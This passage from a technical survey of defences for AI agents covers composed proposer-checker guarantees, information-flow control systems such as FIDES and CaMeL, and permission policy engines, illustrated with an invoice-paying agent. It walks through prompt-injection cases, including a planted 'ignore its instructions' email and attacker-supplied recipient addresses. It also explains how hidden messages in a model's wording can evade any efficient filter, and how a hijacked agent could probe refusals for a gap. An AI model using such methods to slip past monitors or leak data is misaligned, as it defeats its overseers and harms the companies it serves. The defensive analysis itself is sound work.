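If two parts each succeed 95% of the time, the pair succeeds at least 90% of the time. Similarly, if one part fails at most 4% of the time under attack and the other at most 1%, the pair fails at most 5% of the time. These bounds hold even if the failures are not independent.

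The proof, which Villa and colleagues only sketch, does not seem to cover one case. A proposer might always find a quick way to pay an invoice that skips a required approval. Both components then meet their requirements, since the proposer is helpful and the checker correctly rejects every proposal, yet no supplier gets paid. For the bound to hold, an empty result would have to count as acceptable, or the proposer would have to produce mostly harmless plans by itself. Villa and colleagues do stress that the proposer must cooperate by writing its plan as code with enough structure and documentation for the checker to verify it.

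The part of the theorem that matters most for security still holds despite this problem. A harmful result can reach the user only if the checker wrongly accepts it, whatever the proposer does. The trusted computing base for preventing harm therefore includes the checker but not the language model that proposes actions.

The theorem is therefore only as useful as the checker is trustworthy. A few lines of ordinary software can confirm that a payment matches an open order, and a supplier's persuasive wording cannot affect the result. Judging whether a plan is harmless in general would probably require another language model. In the design that Villa and colleagues analyse, the checker also reads the accompanying text, so a malicious email can contain instructions aimed at both models. The theorem assumes that the checker withstands such attacks but does not show how to build one that does.

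### Outputs that no filter can catch

For some kinds of harm, an adequate checker may not exist. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter can run longer than the model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which somebody can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The creator multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, picks a number r, and asks for

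r^(2^t) mod n

This is the remainder after starting with r, squaring t times, and dividing by n. Anyone can find it by squaring t times, but the creator can use the primes to take a shortcut. With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 16. The creator calculates that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and so needs only 2^4 = 16.

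Ball and colleagues then hide a message in a model's choice of words:

1. They take a harmless model. It chooses words partly at random, so an answer could have many wordings. They give a way of sampling that lets anyone who knows the model work back from the text to the random bits behind it.
2. They build a second model that replaces those bits with a puzzle and a harmful message, encrypted so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. Until somebody solves the puzzle, all this looks like random bits, and the text looks like the first model's text.
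3. They make the puzzle too long for any efficient filter to solve.
4. They define an output as harmful if it contains a hidden message of this kind.

A filter then has to block the two models' outputs at almost the same rate, so it either lets the harmful ones through or blocks the harmless ones too. The proof assumes that no one can speed up the squaring without knowing the primes, even with many computers in parallel. Cryptographers believe this but haven't proved it. A quantum computer could break this puzzle but might not break some others.

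A related theorem concerns filters on incoming text, which are closer to the problem of prompt injection. If the filter is much faster than the model, as a small classifier would be, an attacker can encode an instruction in an innocent-looking message that the model runs long enough to decode but the filter does not. The theorem requires a model that was built to look for such encoded messages. Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker used one in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

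Villa and colleagues object to how Ball and colleagues define harm. Ball and colleagues change the model and the definition of harm together, rather than showing that filters miss harm under a fixed definition. An output is then harmful because it carries a secret message that can be detected only with the new definition. Villa and colleagues argue that this contradicts their notion of completeness, which requires judging a system by a φ fixed in advance. They also point out that the harm must be computationally hard to recognise for the filter but not for the definition.

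The objection narrows what the theorem covers but doesn't refute it. The theorem doesn't imply that a wrong payment can pass every check, because the harm lies in the account, amount and order number, which a program can read. Confidentiality is more exposed, because a model that shared a secret key with a dishonest supplier could hide a competitor's prices in the wording of a polite email. The harm would be real because the supplier could decode the prices. (Ball and colleagues use a shared key in another of their results on incoming text.) Reading the email more closely wouldn't help, so the company would have to control who receives email from an agent that has seen the prices.

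### Nobody can compute "helpful"

Villa and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their whole approach, which is that no program can compute φ. They give the example of an assistant that is asked about the user's next meeting and answers that it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless, and only a person can reliably tell that it is useless. People also disagree about what is helpful or harmful, so φ may differ between the user, the developer and a regulator.

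Cryptography doesn't have this difficulty, because a program can check whether an attacker has recovered a key. Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a system is at least as hard as some well-studied mathematical problem. Nobody has such a proof for the behaviour of a language model, so nobody can calculate its ε. Testers can only find a lower bound for ε, by finding an attacker that achieves it. For instance, Gray Swan's newer automated attacker greatly raised this bound for Claude Opus 5.

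Still, a definition that nobody can compute can support a proof about how parts fit together. The bound for the proposer and the checker holds for any φ, apart from the missing case. To get a score, testers have to replace φ with something they can evaluate, such as an answer key or a panel of judges, and the score then measures that replacement rather than φ. A τ-bench score, for example, doesn't reflect whether the agent got the customer's confirmation.

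Business tasks are easier than conversation in this respect, because much of φ is computable. For example, a program can check whether a payment matches an open order. Engineers can enforce the computable part and estimate the rest.

### Events that the specification leaves out

An agent can satisfy a specification and still do harm if the harmful act isn't in the specification's vocabulary. Barke and Murali imagine a rule that an agent should reply to a sender's email unless the address doesn't accept replies. The log records only when the agent reads or sends email. Suppose the agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies. A monitor checking the log finds that the agent read the email and then replied, and it reports no violation because nobody defined leaking a password as an event.

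Schneider warned of the same problem in 2000. A rule against sending messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, and some of these may be hard to find. In Copilot, loading an image turned out to be a way of sending data.

Barke and Murali suggest forbidding actions by default. The specification lists what the agent may do, and the monitor blocks everything else. If the agent may only read email and reply to it, the password leak is outside the list even though nobody anticipated it. However, the monitor also blocks useful actions that nobody anticipated, and handling unforeseen situations is much of the reason for using an agent. A short list is probably enough for the invoice agent.

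A list of permitted actions doesn't stop an agent from doing harm through one of them. The agent could put the password in the text of its reply, and the log would again show that it read an email and then replied. To catch this, the monitor would need a record of which data influenced the reply, and a log of emails read and sent doesn't include that.

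## What can be guaranteed by tracking where data came from?

Software that tracks where an agent's data came from can guarantee that text from outsiders never determines which consequential actions the agent takes, and that the agent never copies confidential data into a message to someone who is not allowed to read it. Both guarantees hold however badly the language model behaves, provided the data is labelled correctly. They do not ensure that the agent's work is correct, and some tasks become impossible unless a person steps in.

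Security engineers call this technique information-flow control. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and restricts each action according to the labels of the data that influenced it. Researchers developed it for ordinary programs decades before anyone applied it to agents.

### Labels and how they combine

Denning set out the usual way of ordering labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Costa and colleagues apply it to agents by labeling data as either public or secret, and as either trusted or untrusted. Public is less restrictive than secret because anyone may receive public data, and trusted is less restrictive than untrusted because trusted data may influence any action. Data may move only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

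Combined data takes the more restrictive label. With ⊔ for "combined with":

public ⊔ secret = secret

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A secrecy label can also list the people who may read the data. Anything derived from two documents is then open only to people who may read both. Suppose the purchasing team and the accounts manager may read the price lists of both Harlow Paper and a rival merchant, while each merchant may read only its own. A comparison of the two price lists is open to the purchasing team and the accounts manager, but to neither merchant. Neither price list's label is stricter than the other's, but the combined label is stricter than both. Denning's lattice is an ordered set of labels in which any two have a combined label like this.

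Labelling a language model's output is harder because software cannot determine which parts of the context influenced it. The safe approach is to assume that all of them did and give the output the combined label of everything in the context. A single supplier email then makes all later output untrusted.

Costa and colleagues use these labels in two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data.
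- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under the second rule, an agent can still be hijacked, but it could then send Harlow's prices only to people already entitled to see them. The first rule on its own lets an employee release confidential data on purpose, because it requires only that the instruction to send the data come from a trusted source.

### Direct and indirect leaks

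The strictest guarantee of secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer described in 1982. Take two starting situations, d₁ and d₂, with the same public data but different secrets, and write this as d₁ =ₚ d₂. Noninterference requires that an observer who sees only public data cannot tell the resulting runs apart:

if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then run(d₁) =ₚ run(d₂)

Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents, because enforcing it would essentially mean that an agent could write nothing public after reading anything secret. Their system enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take the steps that the agent actually took in one run, and treat them as a single function g that turns the company's data before the run into its data afterwards. Explicit secrecy requires that

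if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

This property holds the steps fixed and varies only the data. It therefore rules out copying a secret into a public place, but does not cover what a secret reveals by influencing which steps the agent takes.

For example, suppose the company has a standard letter saying that it will place no new orders this quarter. The letter is public, but the paper budget is secret. The company tells its agent to send Harlow the letter if the budget has run out. It has, so the agent passes the stored letter to the email tool. The text doesn't depend on the budget, so it keeps its public label and the policy engine allows the email. The run satisfies explicit secrecy, because the same step would send the same letter whatever the budget was. But the agent has violated noninterference, because Harlow can tell from the letter's arrival that the budget has run out.

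One letter reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, possibilities, enough to identify a price to the cent up to about $10,000. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps as a reasonable compromise because most practical attacks copy data directly, as the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot did.

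Stronger guarantees are possible for more restricted agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for describing agents and proves a noninterference theorem for it. In one of its examples, the planner writes its code before reading any data, so a malicious email cannot change the subject or body of the message the agent sends.

### The Project X emails

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top email to an attacker. Suppose the company treats the text of every email as untrusted and lets the agent send email only from a trusted context. With the simplest planning loop, which adds every tool result to the context, the run goes like this:

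1. The user makes the request. The context is trusted.
2. The agent searches the mailbox. The policy engine allows this because reading is not a consequential action.
3. The emails enter the context, which becomes untrusted.
4. The model proposes sending an email to the attacker. The policy engine blocks it because the context is untrusted.
5. The model proposes sending the summary to the manager. The policy engine blocks this too, for the same reason.

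Blocking step 5 stops the attack, but it also keeps the agent from completing the task. The policy engine doesn't check whether an email looks malicious, so it would block step 5 even if every email were harmless. The context also stays untrusted, so the agent cannot take any further consequential action in this run.

The solution is to keep the emails out of the planner's context. The harness stores them in a variable and gives the planner's model only the variable's name. When someone has to read the emails, a second model with no tools does so, and the harness stores its answer in another variable:

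```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")                      # untrusted
summary = ask_second_model("Summarise progress", emails)  # untrusted
manager = look_up_manager()                               # trusted
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)                      # allowed
```

The planner's context remains trusted because it never contains the emails or the summary. The manager's address comes from the staff directory, which outsiders cannot edit. The company can now use a more precise rule for sending email, under which the choice of tool and the recipient must be trusted but the body need not be. The manager may not be a permitted reader of every email, but the user asked to send the manager the summary, so the company can treat sending it as a deliberate release.

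The second model reads the malicious email and may obey it. It can't forward anything, but it can return a false summary. An attacker could have it report that Project X is on schedule, or leave the summary empty. The company could require the body to be trusted as well, but the agent could then never send a summary of outside email. Instead, the company can keep the untrusted label on the summary and show the label to the manager. The label also matters if the manager's own agent reads the summary, because the planted instruction might reach that agent too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies injections that cross between agents in this way.

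Now suppose the user wants the summary to go to the new project lead, whose address is in one of the emails. The second model extracts an address, which may have come from the attacker's email. The address is therefore untrusted, and the policy engine blocks sending the summary there unless a person approves.

### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A "privileged" model has tools and receives only trusted text. A "quarantined" model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes variables between them and carries out the actions. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer only if the controller has checked that it comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

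Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design. An attacker could also use a malicious email to make the assistant display an encoded copy of private data and persuade the user to paste it into a website.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw in his pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has planted a different address in the notes, the privileged model makes the right tool calls in the right order but sends the document to the attacker. Separating the models protects only the choice of actions, so labels are also needed to protect the arguments.

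### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems published in 2025 combine the two-model pattern with labels: FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, and CaMeL, by the DeepMind researchers who found the flaw.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool has returned data. The program is in a restricted form of Python, much like the four lines above. It runs in a special interpreter, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The interpreter records which variables came from which others, and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs the company's policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as ordinary Python functions. The tags on Bob's address show that it came from the notes, so the interpreter can prompt the user for approval.

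FIDES chooses one action at a time. It hides a tool result only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner can still read trusted details such as an automatic timestamp. The planner can also open a variable and read the raw text, which makes the context untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, regard this as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES can adapt to what it reads, but it then needs approval to act on it.

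CaMeL's design can keep a company's emails private from the provider of the larger model, which does the planning. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so a small model on the company's own machines can do it.

Both systems assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy, and that only outside data may be malicious, so neither would have stopped the fake email connector that copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Both systems also need tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`, rather than clicks on a screen. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about designs in which an agent writes code to solve a task, but it also applies to FIDES.

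### How much usefulness is lost

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and rejected them. One reason they give for rejecting such cases is that the program sometimes counts a tool call that the policy engine has blocked.

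This result is less impressive than it sounds. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels given to FIDES matched exactly where attacks could come from. A company has to work out for itself which fields to label as untrusted. The test also used a looser rule than the Project X example. This rule checked whether the tool call was trusted but ignored the trust labels of its arguments, so the test didn't cover whether the system refuses a recipient taken from an email.

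The benchmark is more informative about usefulness. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
| Basic, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, under the same checks, FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. With the checks off, FIDES does 6.3 points worse than the basic planner with o1 and 23.7 points worse with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls.

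A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an unprotected agent. Against that baseline, the loss is about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. These models are old, and stronger ones handle variables better. But some of the loss is deliberate, because many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. Under attack, FIDES with GPT-4o still completed about 50% of tasks, so attackers gained little by trying to disrupt it.

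The evidence on CaMeL is broadly similar. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo CaMeL is much more secure than several lighter defences, such as marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues give a single figure for CaMeL and FIDES, a drop in task completion of up to 30%, although the FIDES figures for GPT-4o show a slightly larger drop. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested CaMeL as a rival to its own system, found it significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

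### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas the benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check. They therefore measure two things:

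- The HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of approvals needed on the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals per task.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks completed with no human help. The paper also introduces PRUDENTIA, an agent built on top of FIDES. Its model receives the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that would fail a check. The model must also justify opening a variable before it does so.

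The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and the others ask only when a check fails.

| Agent | Completed with any number of approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

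PRUDENTIA needed roughly one approval for every ten tasks it completed. Fewer requests are also safer if people review each one more carefully. The experiment did not test this, because it assumed that a person would approve every request. PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES (23.8 against 7.8), although it completed slightly more tasks.

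Part of the saving comes from endorsement, in which a person vouches for a piece of data and the system relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. With endorsement, a person approves the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions, and the agent then carries them out.

However, endorsing an email authorizes more than approving a single action does. If an attacker had hidden an eleventh item in the email, the agent could carry it out without asking again. The person would have to notice the item while reading the email, whereas with separate approvals they would see the action itself. Endorsement therefore suits short, readable data better than long threads or documents.

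PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals in WASP, a test of agents that use a browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what other people have written.

All this takes more computing, and the extra steps make the agent slower. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. For 50,000 invoices a year, the basic agent would cost about $190 and PRUDENTIA about $1,900, a difference that is small compared with a single fraudulent payment.

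### Who assigns the labels

The labels usually come from small pieces of code around each tool, which mark data as the tool returns it. Someone has to decide which labels that code assigns. *GIF* (2026) notes that both its own system and earlier systems for agents assign labels by rules of thumb. For example, Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely since.

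Trust is hard to assign because data from a trusted source can include text from an untrusted one. If a company trusts every email that its mail server verifies as coming from a colleague's address, it will also trust a supplier's message that a colleague forwards. The invoice agent's purchase orders have the same problem if they include a comment field that suppliers can fill in through a website. The engineers would have to label that field as untrusted and the order total as trusted.

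Companies also add tools faster than anyone can label them. *APPA* (2026) therefore records the unlabelled sources that have influenced an agent's data, alongside the known labels. It allows an action only if that action would still be allowed after someone labelled those sources, so engineers can label the most important tools first.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its security policies. This requirement makes Willison nervous. He has worked on application security for two decades and still has trouble thinking such policies through. A company can give the job to specialists, but someone using a personal AI assistant would probably have to do it alone.

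### How to lower a label safely

Labels become more restrictive as data combines, and the basic scheme has no way to relax them again. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied it in simulated systems, varying the number of agents, how they connected and which tools each had. These choices strongly affected how much usefulness the systems lost, but no arrangement prevented the loss entirely. Any practical system therefore needs ways to relax labels.

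One way is to work out which inputs influenced an output. In a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that Costa and colleagues describe, software looks for the messages that affected the model's answer and has the model answer again with only those messages. The new answer needs only their labels, because the model did not receive the other messages. *Sightline* (2026) estimates the influence without generating a new answer. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got through a FIDES-style policy. Even so, the label is an estimate, and an attacker could look for text whose influence the software fails to detect. Relabelling a document as trusted because a classifier found no injection in it has the same weakness.

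A more reliable way is to limit what untrusted data can express. FIDES can force the second model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and record this restriction in the label. A "yes" can't contain an instruction to email an attacker, so a policy may let it influence a consequential action. How safe this is depends on the question, because an attacker may still control the answer. A false answer to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" can add a false meeting to a calendar, while a false answer to "Should we pay this invoice?" can get the attacker money. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

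Engineers could replace the invoice agent's payment tool with one that accepts only an order number. The second model reads the supplier's email and chooses from that supplier's open orders. Ordinary software then takes the amount and the bank account from company records. A malicious email could still get the wrong order paid, or get one paid before the goods arrive, but it could not change the amount or the account.

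Lowering a secrecy label allows information to be released. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that classifies such releases by what information goes out, who may release it, where and when. Its own system allows each release only once, for a particular recipient and an exact message. If a manager approves sending a price comparison to the auditor and the agent then changes a figure, the approval no longer applies. The system does not control what the auditor does with the comparison afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in general, because whether sharing is right depends so much on the situation. Their agent instead asks the user about each message.

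### Tasks that remain out of reach

Information-flow control cannot safely automate a task that requires untrusted text to determine the action without restriction. If a user tells the agent to follow any instructions in a customer's email, an honest request and an attack have the same label. A fixed list of permitted actions helps when engineers can predict the possible requests. Otherwise a person has to approve either the data or the action.

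Tracking where data came from also cannot detect the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads $1,840 as $1,480 on a trusted purchase order, the wrong amount is still labelled as trusted. In one AgentDojo task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them in variables. The model never opened them, judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone, and changed the password. The guess happened to be right, but the rules would also have allowed the password change if it had been wrong.

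Labels also do not prevent an agent from exceeding its authority. If the invoice agent renewed the document-signing subscription because of a reminder in the company's own calendar, the payment would pass every check on where the data came from, because all the data would be trusted.

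## How are an agent's permissions written and enforced?

A company writes an agent's permissions as rules about which tool calls it may make, for whom and for which task. A policy engine outside the model checks each call against these rules before it runs. Unlike tracking the origin of data, such rules can stop the invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription. Software can check calls quickly and reliably, but writing rules that permit exactly what a task needs is much harder. Several recent systems have a language model write them.

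### The agent, the user and the task

The invoice agent's permissions should depend on which agent it is, whom it is working for and what task it has. OpenAI advises companies to give every agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. If the agent logged in as a clerk, it would have all the clerk's permissions, and no one could tell from the payment system's records whether the agent or the clerk had acted.

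A call should go ahead only if the agent, the user and the task all permit it. Writing A(x) for the set of calls that x permits, the agent may make the calls in

A(agent) ∩ A(user) ∩ A(task)

If the invoice agent isn't allowed to read payroll records, it can't read them for a clerk who is. An intern who isn't allowed to pay suppliers can't use the agent to pay them either. In the ServiceNow attack, the agents had all the permissions of the administrator who had started them. If their permissions had also been limited to what they needed to categorise one ticket, they could not have copied a different, confidential ticket.

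OpenAI's guide describes how credentials can carry this information. For the invoice agent, the process might look like this:

1. A clerk signs in through the company's single sign-on and tells the agent to process today's invoices.
2. The agent's server proves separately which program it is running, without using a stored password.
3. The company's login service issues a task token, which records the clerk, the agent and the purpose.
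4. When the model requests a payment, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that works only at the payment system, only for paying invoices, and only for five minutes, say. The model never receives the credential.
5. The payment system checks the credential, applies its own rules, and records the clerk, the agent and the task next to the payment.

If the agent starts every night on a timer, no clerk signs in, so the token identifies the scheduling system instead. The company then has to decide which employee is responsible for the payments.

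Short-lived credentials also make it easier to stop a hijacked agent. OpenAI recommends that the company stop issuing credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and alert the systems the agent uses. The company should also check that access it has already granted has ended. A five-minute credential limits the damage if one of those systems misses the alert.

### Handing work to another agent

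A sub-agent should never gain permissions through delegation. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express this as rules for combining the permissions of the agent that delegates (the parent) and the one that receives the work. In simplified form:

- The sub-agent may use only tools that both agents are allowed to use.
- Its budget is no larger than what the parent has left.
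- Any human approval that the parent needs, the sub-agent needs too.
- If the two agents have different security levels, the stricter one applies.

Suppose the invoice agent asks a supplier-relations agent to find out why six boxes are missing. The supplier-relations agent can normally read the accounts mailbox, look up orders and edit supplier records. The invoice agent cannot edit supplier records, so the supplier-relations agent loses that ability while it works on this request. If a malicious email leads the invoice agent to request a change to a supplier's bank account, the supplier-relations agent therefore can't make it.

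The rule about tools can be too strict, since agents often delegate because the sub-agent has a tool they lack. A company could list the extra tool in the original task, so that the permission comes from whoever set the task and not from the sub-agent.

Tripathi and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, evaluated their system and found that it intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, missing about one in 20, and still completed 86.9% of tasks. Even permissions that combine correctly can be wrong, for instance if someone has misclassified a tool as harmless.

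The rules also require each agent to know whom it is working for. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) finds that under Agent2Agent, the leading protocol for communication between agents, an agent learns which agent called it, but not who started the chain of calls or what happened in between. If credentials also work for anyone who holds them, a compromised agent in the middle of the chain can reuse the ones it passes along.

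Existing internet standards already address much of this, as Lotfi and colleagues point out. They extend OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another:

- RFC 8693 lets a program exchange one token for another and keep a signed record of who delegated to whom.
- RFC 8707 ties a token to the service it is meant for.
- RFC 9449 ties a token to the program that received it, so a stolen copy is useless.

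The difficulty is that agent protocols treat these protections as optional, so an agent can't assume that the agents it deals with use them.

### Standards for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these RFCs, had no standard specifically for agent identity as of August 2026. OpenAI's guide from that month cites the draft "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization", by Kasselman and others, then at version 03. It was an individual draft, which its writers had submitted but the IETF had not adopted.

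The American standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering international standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's centre for AI standards asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and has since published a summary of the responses. A separate NIST paper on agent identity and authorisation was open for comment until 2 April.

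That paper is part of a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can use existing identity standards for agents. Pillsbury also notes that NIST's work is not binding but often influences what regulators expect and what buyers require. Until something more specific exists, a company has to put together its own arrangement from the OAuth standards.

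### From a proposed payment to a decision

A valid credential would not stop the subscription renewal, because a renewal is also a payment. The company needs a rule that distinguishes the two, and a policy engine to apply it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the engine's work as a cycle of intercepting a call, evaluating it and committing the result:

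1. The harness sends the model's proposed call to the engine instead of to the payment system.
2. The engine calculates what the situation would be after the call.
3. It applies the policy to that future situation.
4. If the policy permits it, the engine runs the call and saves the new situation. Otherwise it discards the calculation and returns an explanation to the model.

The engine holds a state s, and Δ(s, t) is the state that a call t would lead to. The engine allows t only if the policy accepts Δ(s, t). Suppose the invoice agent may pay out $20,000 a day and has paid $18,500 so far. A request for $1,840 would raise the total to $20,340, so the engine blocks it and the recorded total stays at $18,500. A request for $1,200 would go through.

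The engine should take its facts from company records, not from the model, because a malicious email could cause the model to report an order that doesn't exist.

The invoice agent's rule might look like this. The engine reads it from the top and stops at the first line that applies.

```
on pay_invoice(supplier, amount, purchase_order):
    s = supplier_file.find(supplier)
    o = order_system.find(purchase_order)

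    if s is missing or s is not approved:   refuse
    if o is missing or o is not open:       ask a manager
    if o belongs to another supplier:       refuse
    if amount > o.unpaid:                   refuse
    if o.type is "contract":                ask a manager
    if amount > 5000:                       ask a manager
    otherwise:                              pay the account listed in s
```

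The table applies this rule to the Harlow Paper invoice, an inflated invoice with the same order number, and the subscription renewal. For the renewal, the agent quotes PO-3120, last year's subscription order, which somebody forgot to close.

| Check | Harlow Paper, $1,840, PO-4471 | Harlow Paper, $4,600, PO-4471 | Signing service, $600, PO-3120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
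| Open order | Yes | Yes | Yes, by mistake |
| Order belongs to supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount within unpaid balance | Yes | No, only $1,840 is unpaid | Yes |
| Not a contract | Yes | Not reached | No |
| At most $5,000 | Yes | Not reached | Not reached |
| Decision | Pay | Refuse | Ask a manager |

Only the line about contracts stops the renewal, and it works because somebody in purchasing marked the order as a contract. The engine cannot determine whether an order is a contract, so the order system is part of the trusted computing base, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

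Explaining a refusal helps an agent correct an honest mistake, such as a mistyped order number, but it also helps a hijacked agent find a request that passes. One system's standard refusal includes the advice "Please try other tools or arguments". This advice is harmless if the rules have no gaps, but a company that isn't sure of its rules should limit the number of retries and alert someone when an agent reaches the limit.

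### Rules that people write in advance

The simplest arrangement is for people to write all the rules before the agent starts. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns a personal assistant that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
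enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. If the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the transfer goes through at once when Bob is their son, but needs confirmation when Bob is a new colleague. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, household robots and self-driving cars. It prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of the cases with code-writing agents, and checking the rules took milliseconds.

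Rules written in advance suit the invoice agent, which does the same job every morning, but they suit a general assistant less well, because the right permissions depend on what the user asks for. The assistant should be able to delete emails when the user wants the mailbox tidied, but not when the user wants a summary. A single policy for every task will give it too many permissions for some tasks or too few for others.

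### Policies written for a single task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent acts. The model receives the user's request and some information that outsiders can't easily alter, such as the names of the user's folders. It never receives the contents of emails, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then checks each action against the policy.

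Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, using an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion completed 12.2 tasks but did not block inappropriate actions.

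A test with one planted email provides little evidence about security, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary. Conseca also has trouble when the agent learns what to do only from an email, because it sets the policy before the agent reads that email.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permission policy change during a run. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

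The danger is that a malicious email could persuade the model to propose a dangerous change. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. The change is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

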